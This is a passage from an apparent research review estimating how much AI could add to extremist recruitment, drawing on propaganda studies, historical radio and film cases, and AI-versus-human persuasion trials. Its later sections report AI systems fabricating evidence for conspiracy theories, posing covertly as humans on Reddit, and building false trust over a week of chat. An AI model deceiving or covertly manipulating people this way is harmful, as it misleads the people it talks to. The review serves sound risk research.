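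Direct evidence shows that people select what they watch. *Anger, Anxiety, and Selective Exposure to Terrorist Violence* describes a two-wave survey in which Americans could choose whether to watch raw footage of the Boston Marathon bombing. Anger made people more likely to watch violent terrorist content, and anxiety made them avoid it. The footage was not propaganda, but an angry person who chooses to watch an attack may well choose extremist videos for similar reasons. Some traits could also lead people both to encounter radical content and to hold radical views. People with low self-control, for example, are more likely to do each.

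Studies that follow the same people over time can account for what each person believed at the start, but the review contains only two. In one, from Israel, exposure to political violence in the media did not predict later radical attitudes once the researchers adjusted for earlier exposure and attitudes. In the other, from Hong Kong, online political and radical activity did predict later radical behaviour, even after a similar adjustment. The two studies measured different things, and two are too few to settle the matter.

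The figures for behaviour are also less reliable than they look. The correlation of 0.23 for passive exposure combines studies of radical content (0.17) with studies of social media use in general (0.29). The correlation was only 0.13 in studies that compared terrorists with other people, against 0.32 in studies that asked people whether they had committed political violence. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think the link is stronger for more serious violence.

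Far more people come across extremist material by accident than search for it. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* cites a study of Belgian teenagers and young adults in which about half had come across radicalizing material by accident and fewer than 4% had ever looked for it. In a British sample, 6.8% had ever searched for violent extremist material online. An experiment with 1,000 participants from such populations would include somewhere between 38 and 68 people who had ever searched for such material, presumably the people a recruiter would most like to talk to.

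Later reviews have not filled this gap. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, also from the Campbell Collaboration, covers 22 randomized experiments, compared with the four on radicalization. But it looks at hateful content in general, and its newest studies date from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, a plan for another review, lists two earlier reviews of how media and extremist content influence radicalization. One is the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues. The other found a link between violent radical content and extremist attitudes but did not calculate an average effect.

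### Messages meant to reduce extremism

Researchers can't freely try to radicalize people, but they can test messages meant to do the opposite. These messages, called counter-narratives, challenge stories used to justify hostility or violence, for instance by showing members of a hated group behaving kindly. If counter-narratives work, that is some evidence that the attitudes underlying extremism can change.

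*Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020), another Campbell review, found 19 studies, most of them with students. In 11 randomized trials, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalization by 0.38 standard deviations on average (0.23 to 0.52). These risk factors were mainly hostility towards another group and seeing that group as a threat. Seven weaker studies, which compared the same people before and after the message, found no clear change.

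Some of the results behind the average are odd. In one trial, film and television clips of helpful Muslim characters greatly reduced participants' wish to keep their distance from Muslims, but greatly increased their scores on a measure of social stigma, which included whether they thought most people look down on Muslims. A message can evidently move two related attitudes in opposite directions, so measuring only one of them would be misleading.

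The plain-language summary of the review reports no effect on intent to act violently. That finding rests on three studies, none of which measured a personal intention to commit violence. One measured Americans' support for military action in Muslim countries, and the other two measured Germans' agreement with extremist statements. Carthy and colleagues themselves call the evidence inconclusive, and it does not rule out that messages can change willingness to fight as well as prejudice.

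The effects of 0.38 for counter-narratives and 0.08 for propaganda also don't show that counter-narratives are almost five times as powerful, because the outcomes are different. It is probably easier to talk a student out of a prejudice that society frowns on than into supporting murder. The trials do give good reason to think that some messages can shift attitudes towards other groups.

### One video and a long conversation

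All four propaganda experiments tested a single exposure, which is very different from talking to a recruiter for two months. A recruiter can find out what the person is angry about, answer objections, drop an argument that isn't working and come back the next day. A video presents the same case to everyone and can't follow up with a viewer who stops watching.

A person's relationship with the source of a message may also affect how much the message changes their attitudes. Wolfowicz and colleagues interpret their results using social learning theory, which holds that people adopt attitudes from those they associate with, especially when the contact is frequent, long-lasting, intense and important to them. A chatbot could meet some of those conditions, while a six-minute clip meets almost none. A contrast among the counter-narrative trials fits the theory. Israeli pupils who met a Polish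 person who had helped Jews during the Holocaust came to see Poles as more similar to themselves, whereas the clips of fictional Muslims made stigma worse. Carthy and colleagues suspect that the personal contact made the difference, although the trials also differed in other ways.

The surveys provide weaker evidence. Attachment to online networks correlated at 0.20 with support for violence, but the correlation fell to 0.07 when Wolfowicz and colleagues removed one study.

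More contact doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion. If ten exposures each moved everyone by 0.08 and the effects didn't fade, the share above the 1% threshold would rise to about 6.3%. If each effect wore off before the next exposure, the share would never exceed 1.23%. People can also tire of a message or notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of occasional, unannounced arguments moved opinion far less than one openly persuasive conversation did.

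An experiment that shows a propaganda video to random viewers estimates its effect on people most of whom would never have watched it. Recruiters need to know the effect on the few who would, which might be much larger, or close to zero because they already agree. Trials in which chatbots argue with believers in conspiracy theories come closer to a recruiter's task than video experiments do, because the chatbot has to respond to a particular person's reasons. But the participants signed up for a study, which is different from choosing to confide in an extremist.

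## What studies of actual joining and violence show

Some economists and political scientists have tried to find out whether messages make people join or attack, rather than only change their attitudes. They have looked for natural experiments, in which an accident decided who received a message.

Radio is the standard example. Two towns might each be 30 miles from the same transmitter, but a ridge blocks most of the signal to one of them, so people there hear mostly static while people in the other town hear the station clearly. The ridge has nothing to do with anyone's politics. If more people in the town with the clear signal go on to join a movement that the station promoted, and the pattern holds across hundreds of towns, the broadcasts are the likely cause.

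Researchers use software to calculate how strong the signal was in each place and how strong it would have been without hills. The second figure depends on the transmitter's power and distance, which the station's owners chose and which may be related to other differences between places, such as how close they are to a big city. Researchers hold that figure constant so that the remaining variation in signal comes from the hills. They then check whether places with good and bad reception already differed before the broadcasts began.

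### The Bund and the Klan

In the 1930s, about 30 million people listened each week to Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose broadcasts combined populism, antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used chance differences in radio reception to estimate his influence. In the 1936 presidential election, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Franklin Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 2.4 percentage points.

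Cities with better reception of Coughlin's broadcasts were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's leading pro-Nazi organization. A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 went with a 9 percentage point higher chance of having a branch in 1940, after adjustment for factors such as city size, unemployment and German population. Wang says in the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that the effect appeared only after Coughlin became more antisemitic in the late 1930s. This makes it less likely that the cities with better reception had simply been friendlier to Nazism all along, since reception of his earlier programmes should then have predicted Bund branches too.

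Still, only 54 cities had a branch, and the data don't show how many people belonged to each. Wang also calculates a persuasion rate of about 28%, the share of listeners whom Coughlin turned against Roosevelt at the polls. A secret vote against a president requires no sacrifice, so this rate can't be used to estimate how many listeners would have joined the Bund.

*The Birth of a Nation*, a three-hour film released in 1915, portrayed the original Ku Klux Klan as heroes. That Klan had dissolved decades earlier, but William Simmons founded a new one six months after the premiere, and by 1924 it had over 4 million members. Ang's paper *The Birth of a Nation*, named after the film, estimates how much the film contributed to membership of this violent group.

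The film needed an orchestra and elaborate projection equipment, so companies toured with it for nearly five years and reached just over 600 counties. Richer and more urban counties were more likely to get it, so comparing counties directly would be misleading. Ang instead relies on the accident of where theatres already were, using whether a county had one in 1914, before anyone could have seen the film, to predict where it was shown.

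By 1930, a Klan chapter had formed in 56% of the counties that showed the film and 25% of the others, a gap of 31 percentage points. The estimate based on theatres is much larger, at 66 points. Two checks support the idea that the film made the difference, rather than something else about towns with theatres. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film, counties with theatres were no more likely than others to get a chapter. Elsewhere, theatres that opened after 1918, when the tour was nearly over, did not predict chapters either.

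The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Ang thinks the simple comparison understates the effect, partly because some screenings left no trace in the newspapers and distributors favoured affluent cities, where the Klan was weaker. But in counties with few church members, the estimate reaches 101 percentage points, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 100. A separate estimate from state membership figures implies one new Klansman for every six white native-born men who saw the film, a persuasion rate of 18%. Its p-value is 0.107, so chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in nine.

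The evidence on violence is even weaker. Lynchings were about four times as likely in the month after the film arrived, but only 15 of the counties that showed it had a lynching or race riot in the following year. Neither increase is statistically significant by the usual tests, although both are when Ang compares them with the results of randomly reassigning the screening dates.

*A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* calls the whole analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise after 1919 and its collapse from 1925. The timing does suggest that other causes account for much of the growth. The Klan had only five chapters on record when the film's tour ended in 1919 but more than 1,000 by 1925, and membership grew rapidly after it set up a Propagation Department in June 1920. If the film had as large an effect as the estimates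 suggest, it probably did so by making towns receptive to recruiters who arrived later.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called for the Tutsis' extermination. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses the country's hills to estimate how many people took part in the genocide because of the station's broadcasts.

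Yanagizawa-Drott measures participation by the number of people the authorities later prosecuted in each village. In total, they prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for less organized individual violence. A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM coverage was associated with 12–13% more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

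Much of this effect was indirect. The station added about 6,000 militia participants in villages that could receive it, and 16,000 more through its effect on neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Individual violence did not spread between villages in this way.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. According to testimony at the United Nations tribunal, RTLM's two transmitters reached only the capital and some other areas, but the killing was nationwide. Violence began early in most areas within range, but also in many areas outside it. The most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards, after most of the killing.

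Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said it had not. Nobody named radio as the most important reason. Most said somebody had approached them in person, usually an official, a prominent local or a group of violent men going from house to house. The minority who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing and to have committed more violence, though they may already have been the most violent. Straus concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, and a later version, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

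These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose radio persuaded a few leaders, who then recruited other men door to door. Those men would truthfully say that a neighbour, not radio, had recruited them. A survey of perpetrators would then miss most of the station's influence, but a comparison of villages would detect it. An effect of 10% is also compatible with radio being a secondary cause.

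Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises a different problem: having reception does not mean people listened. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had reception, and 104 of 1,065 villages had it across at least half of their area. Similar studies elsewhere used surveys or subscription records to confirm that people with better reception listened more, but there was no such check for Rwanda. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages not used to fit it.

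That last test is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because a cause of one-tenth of the violence could easily go undetected among all the other reasons one village was more violent than the next. But the figure of 51,000 is a model's estimate, and a different model might give a quite different number.

### What the messages offered

Radio has also drawn people out of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that later attacked civilians in neighbouring countries. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) describes how Ugandan stations broadcast "come home" messages to its fighters for several years before international organizations took the same messages to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic.

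Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, estimated the messages' effects using differences in radio reception caused by terrain and changes in coverage over time. The messages increased defections and reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces. An earlier version of the paper reports that the LRA looted more to survive after losing fighters. The effect also depended on the local economy. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, high cotton prices strengthened it and high peanut prices weakened it, though the researchers could not determine why.

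The LRA had abducted many of its members, so leaving it is not the reverse of joining an extremist group. Those members may have wanted to leave all along and needed only to hear that they would be safe at home. RTLM may have worked partly in the same way, since its broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. In both cases, people heard what would happen to them if they acted. Such messages can change behaviour without changing ideology, so a trial that measured only attitudes could miss their effect.

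*Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns*, the study of Twitter users, used machine learning to find recruitment messages in Islamic State propaganda from 2015 and 2016. Content about the material, spiritual and social benefits of joining increased online support for the group. Content showing brutal violence reduced support, except among the most extreme supporters.

Results from Afghanistan are consistent with this. Surveys there recorded people's views as Islamic State released new videos and as one of its radio towers reached some areas but not others. Violent videos and broadcasts lowered public support for both Islamic State and its main opponents, and increased support for international forces staying. Videos of Islamic State governing raised support for the group.

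These outcomes are opinions and online statements rather than enlistments, but they come from people closer to the group's intended audience. They also suggest why average effects can be so small. Danning cites work by Adena and colleagues, who found that Nazi radio made people more likely to denounce Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism and less likely to do so in areas without one. When a broadcast attracts some people and repels others, its average effect can be close to zero even though many people have changed. A recruiter who talks to one person at a time can repel fewer people by presenting violence only to those who like it.

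### Friends and messages

Studies of individual recruits often conclude that friends matter far more than propaganda. The thesis *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds, 2016) examined 99 of the roughly 700 Germans who went to fight in those countries between early 2012 and late 2015. They had mostly become involved through people they already knew, within a nationwide network of politically active Salafists, who follow a strict form of Sunni Islam. A related article, *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, found "meager support" for the theory that social media had radicalized them, and only modest support for the theory that poor integration into German society had.

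This is good evidence that people rarely left for Syria without knowing somebody involved, but weaker evidence that propaganda made no difference. The 99 profiles are all of people who went, and everyone in their circles could presumably watch the same videos. To isolate the effect of the videos, a researcher would need to compare these circles with similar ones that had not seen them. Friendships may also leave clearer traces in the records than videos watched alone.

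A hypothetical example shows how personal ties and propaganda can both be decisive. Suppose 1,000 people know a member of a group and 100,000 sympathizers do not. Without propaganda, 1% of those who know a member join and nobody else does, which makes 10 recruits. With propaganda, 4% of those who know a member join, and so does one person who doesn't, which makes 41. Propaganda has roughly quadrupled recruitment, but because 40 of the 41 recruits knew a member, someone who looked only at their friendships might conclude that it hardly matters.

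In Rwanda, radio seems to have influenced a few people, who then recruited the rest. William Simmons deliberately tied Klan recruitment to the film *The Birth of a Nation*. He placed newspaper advertisements for the Klan next to the film's showtimes and marched to the Atlanta premiere with fellow Klansmen.

Some evidence also suggests that a message can take the place of social ties. The film's estimated effect was more than twice as large in counties with low church membership as in those with high membership, and Ang suggests that it substituted for the networks that would otherwise have helped to organize a chapter. The film may have helped people in those counties find one another, but it did not replace contact between members, since those who joined the Klan still met others in it.

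Whether an AI could take the place of a friend in a movement depends on what the friend does for a recruit. A friend can keep a newcomer company, explain what the group expects, vouch for him to other members, travel with him, or make it embarrassing to back out. In Rwanda, some perpetrators said they took part because other Hutus had intimidated them. A chatbot could plausibly provide company and information. It is harder to see how it could vouch for someone to people who have no reason to trust it, and it can't physically intimidate anyone in person. None of these studies tested a machine in the role of a friend, and the German cases end years before chatbots could have filled that role.

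Social ties also affect how many others join after one person is recruited. For every militia member RTLM influenced directly, there were two to three more in neighbouring villages. The formula for added recruits leaves out these indirect effects, so it would undercount if an AI won over people who then recruited their friends. Lonely people, who are thought to be most receptive to a companion chatbot, would presumably have fewer friends to recruit.

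### From broadcasts to conversations

All of these natural experiments compare a message with no message, or with less of it. They can help estimate the volume effect but not the replacement effect, because none compares a broadcast with a human recruiter.

Even for the volume effect, the numbers don't transfer directly. The studies measure effects on whole towns or villages, including people who never heard the message but whose neighbours did. The Klan's 18% persuasion rate is calculated as if the film affected only the men who saw it. If some members joined because of friends who had seen the film, the rate overstates its direct effect on viewers. The overstatement could be large, since among Rwanda's militias the total effect was nearly four times the direct effect.

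Broadcasts and public screenings can also show people what others approve of or want, which a private conversation can't. People who cheered the Klan in a packed theatre could see that their neighbours approved of it too, and RTLM's listeners could tell that the people in charge wanted them to kill. Someone who chats with an AI at home doesn't learn what the neighbours think, although a group could try to fake their approval with many invented personas. But an AI can adapt to the person it is talking to, unlike a film. Conversations with AI might therefore have a larger or smaller effect than these broadcasts did, so the historical estimates don't set an upper or lower limit on that effect.

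The audiences were also unusual. *The Birth of a Nation* was the first blockbuster, and for most Rwandans radio was the only source of news. People today have many competing sources, which may protect them. Coughlin had less influence in counties where more people could read, and RTLM appears to have had more influence in villages with less education.

Researchers chose these cases because historians already suspected that the messages had been powerful. Coughlin's persuasion rate was 28%, compared with the 6–20% that the American Economic Association gives as typical for news media. Danning lists several less famous cases with very different results, including a study by Crabtree and colleagues that found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany, and one by Warren that found less collective violence in African regions with more radios. An estimate for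 AI based on Coughlin or the Klan would therefore start from some of the most successful propaganda studied.

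## Whether AI persuades better than people

The replacement effect depends on whether an AI would do better than a human recruiter in the same conversation. Nobody seems to have compared the two at extremist recruitment, but researchers have compared AI with human propagandists, paid amateurs, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI roughly matched people in the earlier studies, but it did better than every group of people tested in the newest ones, which use stronger models in live conversation.

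### Propaganda articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the topic, 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions. Of the people who would not otherwise have agreed, the original articles therefore persuaded an estimated share of about 30%, and GPT-3's about 25%.

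Two of the 18 AI articles failed to make the intended point. Excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%, and the remaining gap with the human originals was small enough to be due to chance. Goldstein and colleagues also improved the material they gave GPT-3 and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic, which raised agreement to 52.7%, higher than for the human originals. That figure overstates the AI's persuasiveness because they used the survey results to pick the best articles, and an article can rank first partly by luck. Most Americans probably had no settled view on these claims, so the experiment shows how easily an article can give people an opinion, which is much easier than changing one they already hold.

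A Russian influence operation later provided a test outside the laboratory. Its fake American news site, DC Weekly, copied other outlets' articles almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using AI to rewrite them. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found that the site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the change. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. The AI-rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

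Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same month. But the pattern is what we would expect if AI had no replacement effect and made a larger volume possible. This is only a possibility, because readership may not have grown in proportion to the 2.4-fold increase in articles.

### The average of the earlier trials

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and human persuaders did about equally well (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), so an average lead of more than a tenth of a standard deviation for either is unlikely. But chance could not explain about three quarters of the variation between the results. AI's persuasiveness relative to people therefore probably differed between settings, which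 makes the average a poor guide to any particular one.

The evidence was also old by the standards of the field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two asked people how effective a message seemed instead of measuring whether it changed their minds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, thinks newer studies find AI ahead because they put the latest models into live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues gives it weak support. Neither the model nor the format made a statistically significant difference when tested separately. When they adjusted for model, format and subject together, single messages did much worse than conversations. But the same calculation implies that GPT-3 did better against people than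 GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe. With so many adjustments to only 12 results, the statistical model may be fitting noise, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), did pay its human persuaders to succeed. Participants took a ten-question quiz, earning money for correct answers, while a chat partner pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the answer their partner was pushing 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was larger when the partner was pushing a wrong answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI could raise belief in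 conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

The AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. A recruiter has to keep someone's trust for weeks, so an early advantage that shrinks within ten questions might not help much. Still, people would notice a persuader's errors far more quickly in a quiz than in a conversation about politics or religion.

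### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to give human persuaders a better chance against AI. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three were about opinions on ten UK policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes.

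The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and debaters who had competed at world championship level. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised with real participants, and the best could win £1,000. The AI still outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points, compared with 8.2 points for members of the public.

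Debaters may be better at impressing judges than at winning over strangers, so the third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with strangers. The canvassers received £140 an hour and saw the issues a week ahead. They moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no person who persuaded better than the AI.

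The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but also stopped people from using prepared answers. People also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real recruiter faces neither restriction and could ask a chatbot what to say.

### Why the AI was ahead

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. They also brought debaters back with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their earlier performance and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, at 4.2 and 4.1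 points below the unrestricted AI respectively.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could fit more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. AI had no detectable advantage over people after adjusting for the number of claims.

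People's ratings of their partners fit this account. When the researchers restricted the AI, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while its rating for making people feel understood fell by about 7.

The 89% figure overstates the evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion, because it describes 13 group averages and nobody randomly varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Restricting the AI also gave people more time to think of objections. It is unclear why more claims would help. Each one might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

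Whatever the exact cause, the speed test matters for recruitment because an AI that pretends to be human can't send 300 words in a second, and at a human pace it loses much of its lead. Subtracting 4.2 from 8.2 suggests that it would still beat ordinary members of the public by about four points, though the two figures come from different analyses. It might also lose its advantage on a phone call, where an AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow.

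An AI that openly admits to being one could keep its speed, and people may resist it less than expected. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The result may not extend to extremist causes, since people may defend their religion or country more vigorously than their views on exercise.

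### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3p. The share of participants who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with canvassers, and donors who had talked to the AI gave more.

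The result shows that AI's advantage over people can extend beyond changing what someone says they believe. But the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which had worked in earlier research on political action. Part of the AI's advantage may come from that instruction.

The sums were also only fractions of a pound. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that such small decisions may reveal little about real donations. The firm's actual donors gave an average of about £36 each of their own money, whereas participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received. Giving up a few pence, like signing a petition, is a much smaller commitment than joining a violent group.

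### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). That left the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

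The small lasting effect is some evidence that participants were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But it also means that a single conversation with even a very persuasive AI has little effect most of a year later.

The fading of an AI's persuasive effect may matter less for someone who joins a group within days, because they may have friends there by the time it fades. A recruiter would have to keep in touch with everyone else, and there is little evidence on how well that works. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment with people who had been using the same chatbot for a few weeks, and paid them to discuss social media with it. A version that praised social media moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If effects fade at that rate, a conversation every few weeks might be enough to maintain a change, but no study has shown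 that repeated conversations produce a larger change than a single one.

### A week of friendly messages

Recruitment is more like a romance scam than a policy debate, because the recruiter may spend weeks being friendly before asking for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage of such a scam. They told volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

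The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human, particularly on measures of emotional trust and connection. They sent the AI most of their messages, and several described it as kind or a good listener. About 46% installed the app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner.

Those percentages amount to about ten people against four. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. The evidence for the difference in trust is stronger.

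The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. An experienced scammer or a recruiter who believed in the cause would probably have done better. The trial therefore shows that an AI can be better company than a briefly trained stranger with other work to do. Both partners kept to short, casual messages, so the AI can't have earned people's trust by giving them a large number of facts.

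### What carries over to recruiters

Linch doubts that AI persuades as well in the real world as it does in experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and influencing crowds, and places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The main reason is that AI's visible effects on the world are much smaller than the experiments would suggest. Tadepalli similarly argues that there is no sign of mass persuasion, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models.

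This argument is reasonable for total influence, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than people once a conversation begins. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people assigned to the covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy, even though the researchers changed the platform partway through to give it more chances to do so. AI may have little visible influence because few people choose to have such conversations.

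Linch also cites a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of human users. Some of them used invented life stories. People on that forum have also asked to be challenged, so they aren't typical either.

The experiments are a fair but imperfect guide to how AI would compare with a recruiter who approaches strangers online and talks to them by text. AI would probably match an average recruiter of this kind and may well do better. In the policy experiments, AI was more persuasive even than people who relied on warmth. Persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of the human conversations, and the AI's lead over them was still 6 points.

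The experiments are much weaker evidence about recruiters who already know their targets. Hackenburg and colleagues used only strangers as persuaders, and they caution that messages between friends can be unusually effective. Someone's brother or old classmate starts with years of trust and knows what the person is ashamed of or longs for. Nobody has tested an AI against a persuader like that, so subtracting a few points from the published results would not give a reliable estimate of how the two compare.

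Recruitment also depends on what the recruiter can offer. Unlike a canvasser, who can offer only reasons to agree, a recruiter can offer friendship, status and a place in a group. The week-long trial suggests that an AI can provide something people experience as friendship, at least while they think it is human. An AI can also pass on a group's offer of membership or rank, but the value of that offer depends on the group.

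Whether AI persuades better than people also affects fewer recruits than one might expect. In the invented example from the beginning, a conversation with a human recruiter raises the chance of joining by one percentage point, and AI lets the group hold 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000. In the canvasser experiments, the AI's effect was nearly twice the human effect on opinions and about three times on donations. Nobody knows whether either ratio would hold for recruitment, but the table shows what would follow if it did.

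| AI's effect per conversation | Replacement effect | Volume effect | Added recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human effect | −5 | 45 | 40 |
| Equal to the human effect | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Twice the human effect | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Three times the human effect | 20 | 270 | 290 |

An AI three times as effective as a human recruiter would add only 20 recruits by taking over the existing conversations. The other 270 depend on the additional people being as easy to persuade as those in the existing conversations.

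## What deception and personalization add

Human recruiters have always lied and tailored what they say to the person they are talking to, so deception and personalization increase the uplift from AI only if AI gains more from them than people do. That is plausible, since an AI can invent convincing evidence on almost any subject in seconds and can keep track of far more people than a human recruiter could.

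### Lying about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested deception in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

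The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Belief changed by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

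In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence. In the other, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
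| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.55 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when its instructions were to support it.

The model raised belief in the theory by 4.55 points when it had to be truthful, compared with 11.9 points for the standard version of the same model, which had no such rule. The weakness of honest arguments explains only part of this gap, because in about 15% of conversations the truthful version didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the truthful version kept about 64% of the standard version's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Permission to lie therefore seems to have added about four points, a little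 over a third of the standard version's effect.

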